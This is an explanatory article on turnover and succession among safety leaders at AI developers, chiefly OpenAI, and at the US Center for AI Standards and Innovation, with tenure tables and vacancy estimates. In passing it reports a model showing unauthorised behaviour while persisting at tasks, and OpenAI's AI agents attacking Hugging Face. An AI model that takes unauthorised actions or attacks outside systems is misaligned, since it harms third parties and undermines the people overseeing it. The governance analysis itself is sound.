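# Leadership turnover and succession in AI labs and AI oversight bodies

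## Safety leaders and the ways they are replaced

AI developers and the bodies that oversee them rely on a small number of people to judge whether a model is safe to train or release. Turnover and succession cover how organisations choose these people, how long they serve and what happens when they leave. The practical question is how often the person who can block a model release should change, and who should decide. A chief executive who can dismiss a critic at will has final authority over safety, even if that authority formally belongs to someone else. But an overseer whom nobody can remove may keep approving releases out of habit, or keep refusing them for reasons that are no longer true.

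The choice of safety leader matters because test scores alone do not settle whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and two competent people could read the same results differently. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

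Evidence from AI itself is limited to announcements, policy documents and press reports about a handful of organisations over a few years. It shows what kinds of change happen, but is too limited to show their effects. Researchers have studied tenure and replacement more carefully in auditing, inspection, banking and public administration. Overseers in those fields also judge organisations that want their approval, though they seldom work as fast as an AI developer does.

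### Who advises and who can stop a release

A safety leader is anyone formally responsible for judging or limiting the risks of a developer's models, whatever their job title. An oversight body checks the developer's safety decisions from outside the teams that build the models. It may be a board committee, a trust, a government institute or a regulator.

OpenAI has published enough about its positions to serve as the main example. Its head of safety systems publicly answers for the safety of its models. When the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, Saachi Jain, who held the position, explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

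OpenAI's head of preparedness has a narrower job. Preparedness is the company's word for work on severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the head of preparedness develops threat models (accounts of how an AI model could lead to such harm), runs capability tests, sets risk thresholds and decides when a model needs more safeguards or a restricted release.

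OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the final decision on releasing a model to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, rather than to either post. A head of safety could in principle make the decision by delegation, but only for as long as the chief executive wished. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders, first receives reports on the model, assesses the safeguards and can recommend release, further testing or different conditions. Leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and may also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". These rules date from April 2025, but in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document for regulators published the same day, refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for deployment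 decisions.

OpenAI's board, and in particular its Safety and Security Committee, can stop a launch. When OpenAI (2024) set up the committee in May 2024, it could only make recommendations to the full board. Its members included chief executive Sam Altman, who was also a director, and the heads of preparedness and safety systems, so some members were reviewing their own work. Four months later, *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024) announced an independent committee without Altman, led by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The new committee could delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's safety concerns.

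Outsiders can confirm that the committee has this authority on paper, but little about how far it can act alone or whether it has used that authority. Under the 2024 announcement, the committee exercises it "along with the full board", but OpenAI (2025), in an update for the Paris AI summit, attributed it to the committee without mentioning the rest of the board. In an Associated Press interview published by The Independent as *Who is Zico Kolter?*, Kolter said the committee could "request delays" but declined to say whether it had ever held up or altered a release.

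Anthropic has an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect members of its board. The trust therefore influences any particular model indirectly, through the directors and the chief executive they oversee. According to Anthropic, since April 2026 the trust can also request an outside review of the company's risk reports, must approve the reviewers, and receives regular briefings. These powers help the trustees learn what the company is doing, but they don't allow the trustees to halt a release.

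Government testing institutes are in a similar position. A new director at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) may change the quality of its testing, but the power to restrict a release lies with other offices. CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce, evaluates advanced models, including for capabilities that bear on national security. In June 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). The request came from two White House offices, one responsible for cyber security and the other for science and technology policy, rather than from CAISI, according to Techzine's *OpenAI postpones GPT-5.6 and IPO*.

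The people who know a model best mostly advise those who can stop its release, so the decision-makers learn about the model second-hand. OpenAI's board committee, for example, learns about safety evaluations from company leadership. If the head of preparedness leaves and nobody competent takes over, the committee's judgement suffers even though its members have not changed.

### The kinds of change

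Turnover is any change in who holds a post, planned or not. It includes moves within a company, as when OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Madry, then its head of preparedness, in mid-2024.

Rotation is replacement on a schedule fixed in advance, regardless of how well the holder performs. OpenAI expects the chair of its advisory group to rotate. The group's members serve one-year terms, but this is not strictly rotation because leadership may renew them. Succession is the process of choosing and installing the next holder of a post, as when Kolter took over from Bret Taylor as chair of OpenAI's board safety committee in September 2024.

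A post is vacant when it has no permanent holder, though an acting leader may do the job in the meantime. OpenAI advertised its vacant preparedness post in December 2025. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that the company named an interim head of safety in July 2026. By late September, the Associated Press was calling Jain the head of safety systems, without the word "interim".

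A reorganisation changes teams, duties or reporting lines, and it can end a post without anyone leaving. It is also the kind of change that outsiders find hardest to interpret. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Both sides agreed that something had changed, but not on whether the team's function had survived.

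These changes need different remedies, and a single event can require several. In July 2026 OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, resigned, an interim head stepped in, and the safety teams moved under an executive in charge of both research and safety. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) covered the resignation as part of a wider leadership shake-up. The remedy for the resignation is a thorough handover, including written reasons for open decisions and, if the departing head is willing, time with the successor. Even a perfect handover would not address the new reporting line, for which the company needs a list of who is responsible for each safety duty and a route to the board that does not pass through the executive who also has to deliver research results.

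An interim safety head needs written confirmation that they have the full powers of the job, and a date by which the company will make a permanent appointment. An interim head who hopes to keep the job has a reason not to annoy the people making that appointment.

Scheduled changes are easier to prepare for because the organisation knows the date. It can arrange for the old and new holders to overlap, and it can stagger terms so that only part of a group changes at once. But a chief executive who picks the successor can get a more agreeable safety leader without dismissing anyone. Organisations also need to decide in advance who signs off a model while the post is vacant. Companies can promise to keep the post itself. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, committed the company to maintaining the position of Responsible Scaling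 Officer. This makes it harder to abolish the position quietly, but doesn't settle who holds it or for how long.

Some safeguards are tied more to a particular person than to the position they hold. When California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to adopt a new corporate structure in October 2025, their attorneys general made Kolter's oversight a central part of the terms. The Independent noted that the California memorandum names only two people, Kolter and the state's attorney general. How well such a commitment survives a change of chair depends on how its wording applies to the successor.

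### Continuity against fresh judgement

A safety leader who stays in post keeps their technical knowledge of the models, their working relationships with the engineers who will tell them when something looks wrong, and their memory of what the organisation promised. That memory is part of institutional memory, which is what an organisation knows, through its records and its people, about its past decisions and the reasons for them. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable. It put that promise in writing, and published the report when it fell due with Claude Opus 4.6. Such a promise is easy to lose if the people responsible change between launches and nobody has written it down.

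A newcomer lacks this knowledge, which is part of the reason to appoint one. Newcomers ask why the team works the way it does, and they have no past decisions to defend.

An episode at Anthropic shows an advantage and a drawback of replacing safety leaders. In October 2024 the company reviewed its first year under its safety policy and found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It had also left some basic techniques out of certain tests, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed, poorer testing. The change may reflect what staff had learned in a year about the effects of hurrying, or people who had missed a deadline may simply have given themselves a longer one. A newcomer would find it easier to raise the second explanation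 but harder to judge whether the first was true.

Capture is the drift of an overseer towards the interests or outlook of the people they oversee. Years of shared meetings and a common vocabulary can cause it, as can the prospect of a job, even when the overseer acts in good faith. Replacing the overseer interrupts the drift, unless the replacement already shares that outlook.

Organisational inertia is the tendency of an organisation to keep its structures, routines and beliefs after circumstances have changed. It delays the replacement of leaders, because reappointing the incumbent takes no effort, a search takes months, and the people who would have to start one are used to the present arrangement. It can also leave a new leader with little power to change anything, since she inherits a staff trained on the old tests, launch dates set by others, and a body of earlier approvals. Under OpenAI's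 framework, for example, many safeguards carry over from one deployment to the next, and the advisory group aims to recommend steps that are as targeted and "non-disruptive" as possible. Both practices sensibly save effort, but they also mean that a new chair who thinks the old safeguards inadequate has to argue against the default each time.

An organisation can therefore change its safety leader often while its practice hardly changes. But this persistence can be useful, since a good testing routine may continue after the person who fought for it has left.

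### What is unusual about AI

The first difficulty is how quickly the models and safety rules change. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it could develop and deploy better models "more often than ever", and a memo that PYMNTS quoted in July 2026 concerned faster training and shorter release cycles. In June 2026 the OpenAI model in dispute was GPT-5.6, and by the end of September it was GPT-6.1 Astra. A three-month search for a new head of safety, which would be quick for a bank or a ministry, would have taken up that whole interval. Anthropic put version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) into effect in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, according to the policy's title page. A safety leader who took a month to learn the rules that spring might have finished just as they changed.

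Few people are qualified to lead safety work at an AI lab. OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness with experience in large technical systems, security, risk analysis or safety governance, and the ability to turn research findings into operational controls. It offered a base salary of $550,000 plus equity, which suggests that it expected few qualified applicants. Developers also compete for the same specialists. An earlier OpenAI head of safety left to co-found another AI firm. A successor needs to ask follow-up questions, but a predecessor who has joined a competitor may be unavailable or unwelcome to answer them.

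The shortage of qualified people also affects who becomes an overseer. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded an independent research centre and later advised CAISI. This background makes him one of the few people able to question OpenAI's researchers on equal terms, but a critic worried about capture could object to it. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour they can verify. His statement gives little support to the concern about capture so far, though it cannot rule out capture that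 develops over time.

Christiano's appointment gave one oversight body an expert but limited his work at another, CAISI. He kept his advisory role there but agreed to recuse himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations, which are CAISI's main work.

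## Measuring turnover among safety leaders at AI developers

Reporters usually cover turnover one departure at a time, which makes it easy to list the people who have left. A list of posts, unlike a list of departures, shows whether a leader was replaced or the team was dissolved, and how long the post stood empty. For example, Jan Leike and Lilian Weng both left OpenAI in 2024 after leading safety teams there. OpenAI dissolved Leike's team, while Weng's continued under a new head.

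### Building the record

Turnover in a post is hard to track when its duties move to other teams. Dave Willner, OpenAI's head of trust and safety, stepped down in July 2023. By December, according to techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), the company had given up looking for a successor and was replacing his division with three teams. Safety Systems would work on deploying models safely, Preparedness would assess models for danger, and Superalignment would work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) for AI that surpasses human intelligence. It is more accurate to record the post as closed in December 2023 and note which teams took over its work, since tracking the title alone would show a vacancy that never ended.

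Measuring turnover requires three dates for each person who held a post: when they took over, when they stopped doing the job, and when outsiders found out. The last two can be weeks apart. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, then known as OpenAI's head of preparedness, announced on LinkedIn in April 2025 that he had moved to another job in the company three weeks earlier. Sometimes no exact date is public. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the company had closed the team "in recent weeks", so the closure can be dated only to January or February.

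Leaving a post and leaving a company are also separate events. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reported that Johannes Heidecke had been head of safety systems for two years when he left in July 2026. But Weng, his predecessor, left OpenAI in November 2024, only 20 months earlier. The two-year figure could still be right if Weng gave up the post some months before she left the company.

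Exact dates can also identify people whom a report does not name. On 9 July 2026 Chang (2026), in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*, reported that one of OpenAI's top "safety and policy executives" would leave on 24 July. This was almost certainly Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, because 莊, in *OpenAI再失一名元老*, reported that Achiam had announced on 8 July that he would leave on that date. Wired broke the news of Heidecke's departure on 10 July, so a reader could easily mistake him for the safety chief in Chang's headline.

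The record should also show whether each tenure ended with the holder leaving the company, moving to other work inside it, or losing the post in a reorganisation. The company's description is one piece of evidence. When OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Madry, its first head of preparedness, it told staff that he would have a "bigger role within the research organization". A person who saw the announcement told The Information that the new job didn't appear nearly as prominent as the old one. These accounts support recording a reassignment, but not a promotion or a demotion.

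A vacancy ends when the next holder starts work, but often only the announcement is dated. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman announced on 3 February 2026 that Dylan Scandinaro, from a safety team at Anthropic, would be the new head of preparedness (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*).

Some safety leaders are still in their roles when data collection ends. Leaving them out makes the average tenure look too short, because the people who stay longest are the most likely to still be serving. Counting their time so far as a completed tenure also understates the average. The record should show the months they have served and mark the tenure as ongoing.

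### Changes at OpenAI

The table applies these rules to five areas of safety work at OpenAI.

| Area of work | Leader | Start | End | How the tenure ended | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | July 2023 | May 2024 | Both left; OpenAI dissolved the team | 莊; The Next Web |
| AGI readiness | Miles Brundage | No date | October 2024 | Left; OpenAI disbanded the team | Obsolete |
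| Mission alignment | Joshua Achiam | 25 September 2024 | January or February 2026 | Reorganisation; became chief futurist | Platformer |
| Safety systems | Lilian Weng | No date | 2024 | Left the company in November 2024 | Obsolete |
| Safety systems | Johannes Heidecke | 2024 | July 2026 | Left after a reorganisation | The Next Web |
| Safety systems | Saachi Jain (interim) | July 2026 | Running | | PYMNTS |
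| Preparedness | Aleksander Madry | December 2023 | July 2024 | Reassigned | Obsolete |
| Preparedness | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 | Late March 2025 | Moved to other work in the company | Obsolete |
| Preparedness | Vacant | Late March 2025 | 3 February 2026 | | Obsolete; Tang |
| Preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro | 3 February 2026 | Unclear after July 2026 | Disputed reorganisation | Tang |

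Eight people stopped doing these jobs between May 2024 and July 2026. Five left OpenAI, two moved to other work there, and Achiam lost his team in a reorganisation. In three of the five areas, OpenAI closed the team when the first leader's tenure ended, so it never appointed a second leader. Outside assessors should treat these three cases differently from Weng's, because a handover can pass on what a leader knew only if somebody takes over the job.

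OpenAI gave its Superalignment team four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning AI more capable than people, and pledged it 20% of the company's computing power. The team lasted ten months. Leike publicly criticised OpenAI's priorities when he left, and Fortune (2024) reported that the company moved the remaining members into its wider research effort.

*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that, after the closure, some former members joined teams where they could pursue similar projects, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI. But he also estimated that about 30 staff had once worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work, and that only about 16 remained by August 2024. OpenAI did not confirm his estimate. If it is roughly right, the company lost nearly half of these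 specialists over a few months. The table would not show this loss because most of them did not hold leadership roles.

When Brundage resigned, OpenAI moved his AGI readiness team into other departments. He had worked there for over six years, but may have led the team for much less of that time. Press reports often give only a person's total time at the company, which is a poor measure of how long they have held a safety post.

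The table lists the Superalignment and mission alignment teams separately. According to Platformer, OpenAI created the mission alignment team to promote the company's stated mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity, a much broader purpose than Superalignment's technical research. The Next Web and Gizmodo both treated mission alignment as Superalignment's successor. If they are right, the two teams belong on one line, with a four-month gap in the middle of 2024.

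OpenAI called the closure of its mission alignment team a "routine reorganisation", according to *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (Panda, 2026). The team's seven staff moved to other teams. Achiam spent less than six months as chief futurist, a job that involved studying the risks and benefits of AI. OpenAI had not announced a successor when he said he was leaving.

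The handover in safety systems was quicker. OpenAI named Jain interim head when Heidecke's departure became public, so the post had no visible gap. She reports to Mia Glaese, previously head of alignment, who took the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Glaese's post belongs in any future version of the table, since its holder now supervises the head of safety systems. It is unclear whether Jain's appointment is still interim, since an OpenAI spokesperson called her "our head of safety" on 18 August 2026.

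Five tenures in the table have both a start and an end date. They lasted about ten months for Sutskever and Leike (counted as one tenure), 16 for Achiam, 20 for Heidecke, seven for Madry and eight for Quiñonero Candela. The average is just over 12 months. This figure would be low even if OpenAI's safety leaders tended to stay, because the teams are new. Superalignment, the oldest team with a known start, began in July 2023, so none of these leaders could have served much more than three years by July 2026.

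The result also depends on who counts as a safety leader. At least six other people with senior safety or ethics jobs have left OpenAI:

- John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work, left for Anthropic in August 2024.
- Andrea Vallone, who led research on how ChatGPT should respond to users in distress, left in late 2025.
- OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in January 2026 over an allegation of sexual discrimination that she denies, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*.
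- Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*.
- Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left by August 2026 after less than a year.
- David Robinson, the safety transparency lead, had left by early October 2026. He had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

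Including all six would raise the number of departures from eight to 14. But some of them may never have been formally responsible for judging or limiting a model's risks, and most have no public start date for their last job. Anyone comparing turnover over time should fix the list of posts first and keep to it. Otherwise turnover can appear to rise only because reporters have started to cover more junior people.

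### The preparedness post in numbers

Among OpenAI's safety posts, head of preparedness has the clearest history. Obsolete dated the preparedness team's start to December 2023. Madry led the team for about seven months and Quiñonero Candela for about eight, so completed tenures average about 7.5 months.

The post then had no named holder for a little over ten months, from late March 2025 to 3 February 2026. By the end of July 2026, just before the dispute about the team, the post had existed for about 31 months and had been vacant for about a third of that time.

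The start date is the weakest part of this calculation. Mint's *'Things to move fast'* says only that OpenAI announced the team in 2023. If the team began in October rather than December, Madry served nine months and the average completed tenure rises noticeably, to 8.5 months. The vacant share hardly changes, at ten months out of 33, or 31%.

Scandinaro had served about six months by the end of July. A simple way to include his unfinished tenure is to add up all the months that the three leaders served and divide by the number of departures:

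(7 + 8 + 6) ÷ 2 = 10.5 months

This method assumes that a leader is equally likely to leave in any month. If Scandinaro was still head of preparedness at the end of July, 10.5 months is a better estimate of typical tenure than 7.5. If he lost the post in the July reorganisation, there were three departures and the estimate falls to seven months.

Neither figure is reliable. Under the same assumption, two departures in 21 months of service give a standard 95% confidence interval for the average tenure of about three months to about seven years. The calculation can describe what happened to this post, but it can't predict how long the next head will stay. The vacancy is much firmer evidence because it is an observed period rather than an estimate.

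OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness in December 2025, nearly nine months after Quiñonero Candela moved out of the role, and announced one within about two months. Most of the vacancy therefore came before any public search. OpenAI may have been looking privately, or it may have decided it didn't need the role and later changed its mind.

OpenAI's account in April 2025 supports the second explanation. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had recently put "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group". Other preparedness work had gone to several teams working on capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. Agarwal had chaired the group for two months, and the spokesperson said she was in effect leading all the governance work, including judgements about which safeguards a model needed.

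So someone was still doing part of the job during the vacancy. Agarwal could reasonably count as an acting leader for its governance duties, but no single person had publicly taken over the rest. Outsiders learned of her role from a spokesperson's answer to a reporter, and the updated *Preparedness Framework*, published the same day, did not name the group's members. This lack of disclosure also makes her departure in July 2026 hard to interpret. The chair has a one-year term, so she may have handed over the role months earlier, or the group may have lost its chair in the same month as the company lost its head of safety systems.

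There is also no good evidence that the vacancy affected a release. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 about three weeks after Quiñonero Candela moved and published no safety report for it. The company said the model was not at the frontier and did not need a separate report. OpenAI might have made the same decision with a head of preparedness in place. To test whether vacancies affect releases, a researcher would need to compare many releases made with and without a permanent head, and to know which of them raised serious questions.

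### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026, a few weeks after the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the report, as described in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. Constantin was concerned that no single team could now see all the risks together.

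On 18 August OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carried the same statement. The spokesperson said the research leaders for cyber security, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. In an updated article, Constantin acknowledged that The Next Web should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

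In both accounts, specialists in different kinds of risk are responsible for their own subjects. The dispute is over whether these specialists still make up a team. OpenAI can point to their shared manager, Jain, who is in a position to compare the risks, and this answers part of Constantin's concern. But Jain also runs the rest of safety systems, and a shared manager is weaker evidence of a functioning team than a dedicated head, a staff list and a budget. The most useful evidence would be a recent risk assessment that covers all the subjects together and names the person who approved it.

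OpenAI's statement did not mention a head of preparedness. Scandinaro may have kept the title or become one of several subject leaders. By the end of October, the post had existed for 34 months. It had lacked a named head for about ten of those months if he kept the title, or about 13 (nearly two-fifths) if it had been vacant since the end of July.

Dating the change to July 2026 is also a problem because OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that preparedness work was spread across several teams, which Obsolete reported as a restructuring. If spreading the work dissolves a team, OpenAI arguably dissolved this one in 2025, then partly rebuilt it by hiring Scandinaro. Otherwise, the July 2026 arrangement might not count as a dissolution either. A consistent record needs one test for both events, and the simplest is whether the work had its own full-time head. The team clearly lacked one for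 ten months in 2025 and 2026, and it is unknown whether it had one after July 2026.

Databases can record disputed events as settled. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor whose entry *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) states that OpenAI had dissolved the team. The summary is labelled as AI-generated, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's content as its official view. But someone who counted entries in the database would record a dissolution and miss the denial. Several outlets also repeated the Financial Times report, but their articles don't independently confirm it.

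For now, the entry for July 2026 should be "reorganisation; dissolution disputed". A researcher can then run the calculations under both readings.

### Anthropic and other developers

Much less information is available about other developers. At Anthropic, the obvious post to track is the Responsible Scaling Officer, which the company promised in 2025 to maintain. Calculating the average tenure would require the name and dates of service of everyone who has held the post.

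The best-known safety staff to leave Anthropic have been researchers. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter, and Jacob Coxon left in September after warning about the risk of human extinction. These departures are relevant to how Anthropic's safety staff see the company, but neither is evidence of turnover in a post with authority over releases.

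Co-founders Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba left xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February 2026, by which point half of the founding members had gone. Tech Brew described the two men only as co-founders, so their exits are strong evidence of turnover at the top of xAI but show little about who judges its models' safety. This count includes no dated changes at Google DeepMind or Meta because the data are missing, so it doesn't show that their leadership was stable.

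Anthropic has also lost prominent product staff. Three well-known members of the team behind Claude Code, its programming tool, left within about ten days in October 2026. One of them, head of product Cat Wu, soon joined OpenAI, according to Infobae's *Cat Wu, jefa de producto de Claude Code, dejó Anthropic* (2026). A cluster of exits can therefore happen at a developer with a stronger reputation for caution, and in a team that isn't responsible for approving models.

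### Reasons, quiet exits and a baseline

Departure dates are weak evidence of why people left. Quiñonero Candela wrote that he wanted to return to hands-on work, and Achiam said he had no particular reason for choosing that moment. Both explanations may be true but incomplete. People who criticise a company as they leave, as Leike and Robinson did, also give only their side. Gizmodo joked that a head of safety at OpenAI is almost always leaving, but found no direct evidence that Heidecke's exit was part of an effort to cut safety procedures and launch products faster. Its more generous explanation was that a young industry is still working out where in the process it needs safety checks.

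Some departures never become public, or do so only by accident. OpenAI did not publicly announce Madry's reassignment or Bakalar's departure, which the Financial Times revealed (Fortune, 2026). Reporters watch OpenAI closely, and similar changes at smaller or less closely watched developers are more likely to go unnoticed. A comparison based on press reports will therefore tend to make OpenAI look worse than its rivals. The comparison would be fairer if each developer published its safety leaders' names and their start and end dates.

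It is also unclear whether safety leaders leave OpenAI faster than other executives. Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va* (2026) listed many departures from other parts of the company. Three executives left in April 2026: Kevin Weil, a former product chief then leading OpenAI's science work; the head of its Sora video team; and the technology chief for business applications. Barret Zoph, the head of enterprise sales, left in June, five months after returning to the company. Fidji Simo, who ran applications, gave up full-time work in July for health reasons. In August Brad Lightcap left after eight years, and Denise Dresser announced that she was leaving after eight months as chief revenue officer.

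That makes at least seven executives outside safety between April and mid-August, compared with four from safety and ethics (Achiam, Heidecke, Agarwal and Bakalar). The comparison weakens the claim that OpenAI singled out its safety leaders. Axios also reported other explanations for the wider changes, including a shift in business strategy and, according to an unnamed source, the removal of underperforming executives. But these counts are inconclusive without the number of senior posts in each group. If OpenAI had 40 senior posts outside safety and eight within it, for example, safety leaders would have left at almost three times the rate of other executives.

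The short tenures of Zoph and Dresser are not a fair baseline either, because they come from a list of people who left, which omits executives who stayed, such as chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. A proper baseline would require tracking every senior post at OpenAI and at other fast-growing technology companies from the same starting date, including vacancies and tenures still under way. OpenAI's safety posts have clearly changed hands often, but without such a baseline nobody can say how much of that turnover is specific to safety.

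## Measuring turnover at the bodies that oversee AI developers

Governments usually announce who runs their AI institutes, so the dates of leadership changes there are easier to find than those for OpenAI's safety leaders. Deciding who held the job is harder. One example is the US centre that tests AI models, which has had three names in three years. One of its directors may never have started, an official later described another as temporary, and an acting director was already running its parent agency.

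### The United States centre

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at President Joe Biden's direction, and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, became its first director in February 2024. She left a year later, soon after Donald Trump returned to office, and later joined Anthropic.

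In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name dropped "safety", but FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the centre's main role as "more or less the same". It would still test models, help to write voluntary standards and be the government's contact for AI companies. The renaming therefore counts as a reorganisation of one continuing body, unlike OpenAI's dissolution of its Superalignment team. It also shows how little protection the institute had. According to the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick acted under Trump's direction, and he didn't need a vote in Congress.

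No permanent successor to Kelly was publicly known until April 2026, 14 months after she left. The department then chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, but dropped him almost immediately.

Accounts differ on whether Burns ever took office. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that he was still being hired when the department picked Chris Fall instead. Her article originally stated that Burns would leave CAISI, and a note records the change. The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, reported that the department hired the director and fired him within days. The safest approach is to list Burns as "appointed, then removed; start disputed" and give turnover totals with and without him.

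The reason for Burns's removal is also uncertain. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* relayed a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The company was then in a legal battle with the administration, after telling the Pentagon that it could not use Anthropic's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A Commerce official was vaguer, thanking Burns for his willingness to serve and telling Mitchell that the department had decided to go in a different direction.

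The Post's explanation fits the timing, but Burns's LinkedIn profile publicly listed a job at Anthropic from December 2024. Either the Commerce Department knew about the job and the White House did not, or nobody checked, or his past employer was only part of the reason. If the Post is right, the White House could overturn the department's choice even though the department had the formal authority to appoint.

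One could reasonably object to putting a recent Anthropic employee in charge of CAISI. The centre tests unreleased models from Anthropic and its competitors, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, according to the Financial Express. A director could favour a former employer, or competitors could suspect it. Paul Christiano's recusal from model evaluations shows how the centre can handle such a conflict for an adviser, but a director who did the same would be giving up most of the job. But nearly everyone with experience of testing the most advanced models has worked for a developer. Excluding people because of a political dispute with one company also does not address conflicts involving the others.

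### Chris Fall and the acting director

Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. His resignation from CAISI became public on 20 July 2026, about three months after his appointment. The Commerce Department gave no reason, but one of its officials told Axios that the appointment was always intended to be temporary (*Scoop*, 2026).

In April, however, the department's statement to Mitchell called Fall "the next Director" and mentioned no time limit. Axios also learned that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks before the resignation became public. That supports the official's account, because it suggests that the department expected a vacancy by early summer. But it doesn't show what the department and Fall had agreed in April, and an organisation that has just lost a leader after three months has an obvious reason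 to call the arrangement temporary.

If the official is right that Fall was only ever a stopgap, his departure looks less like a failed appointment, but the centre's longer record looks worse. CAISI would then have had no permanent director for the 21 months from Kelly's departure in February 2025 to November 2026, except perhaps for Burns's few days. The centre had a permanent director for about 15 of its first 36 months if Fall is counted as permanent, and for 12 if he is not. Either way, the post lacked a permanent holder for a larger share of the time than OpenAI's head of preparedness post did.

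Raman became acting director when Fall left. He is an engineer and former dean at Purdue University who had taken office at NIST only on 30 June. The American National Standards Institute's column *Movers and Shakers* (2026) confirmed in September that he was leading both organisations. This gives the centre a formal head with authority over its parent agency, which a junior acting leader would lack. It also means that, as head of NIST, he reviews the work of the centre he runs.

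In July the Commerce Department told Axios that it expected to announce a new director "in the coming weeks". Sixteen weeks later, in early November, the Associated Press found that the centre still had no permanent director. Raman, the acting director, had by then led it for longer than Fall had.

### Direction from the White House

Authority over the centre's work was also moving to the White House, so its formal leadership is only part of the record. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, an October 2026 Reuters report published by CNA, relayed The Information's account of the change. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage the centre jointly. The administration now planned to move three of the centre's senior staff to the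 White House, where they would report to both men.

The invitation would date from around April, when the department replaced Burns with Fall, so Fall may have had less control of the centre than his title implied. Kratsios and Cairncross also lead the two offices that asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 in June. Bringing the testers under them would put those who evaluate a model closer to those who can press a company to hold it back.

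A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. Two former government officials later told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report to a White House office informally. Critics worried that the White House could soften or suppress findings the industry disliked. Others thought a closer relationship with the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both groups could be right, since a testing body can gain influence over a release while losing the freedom to publish its findings.

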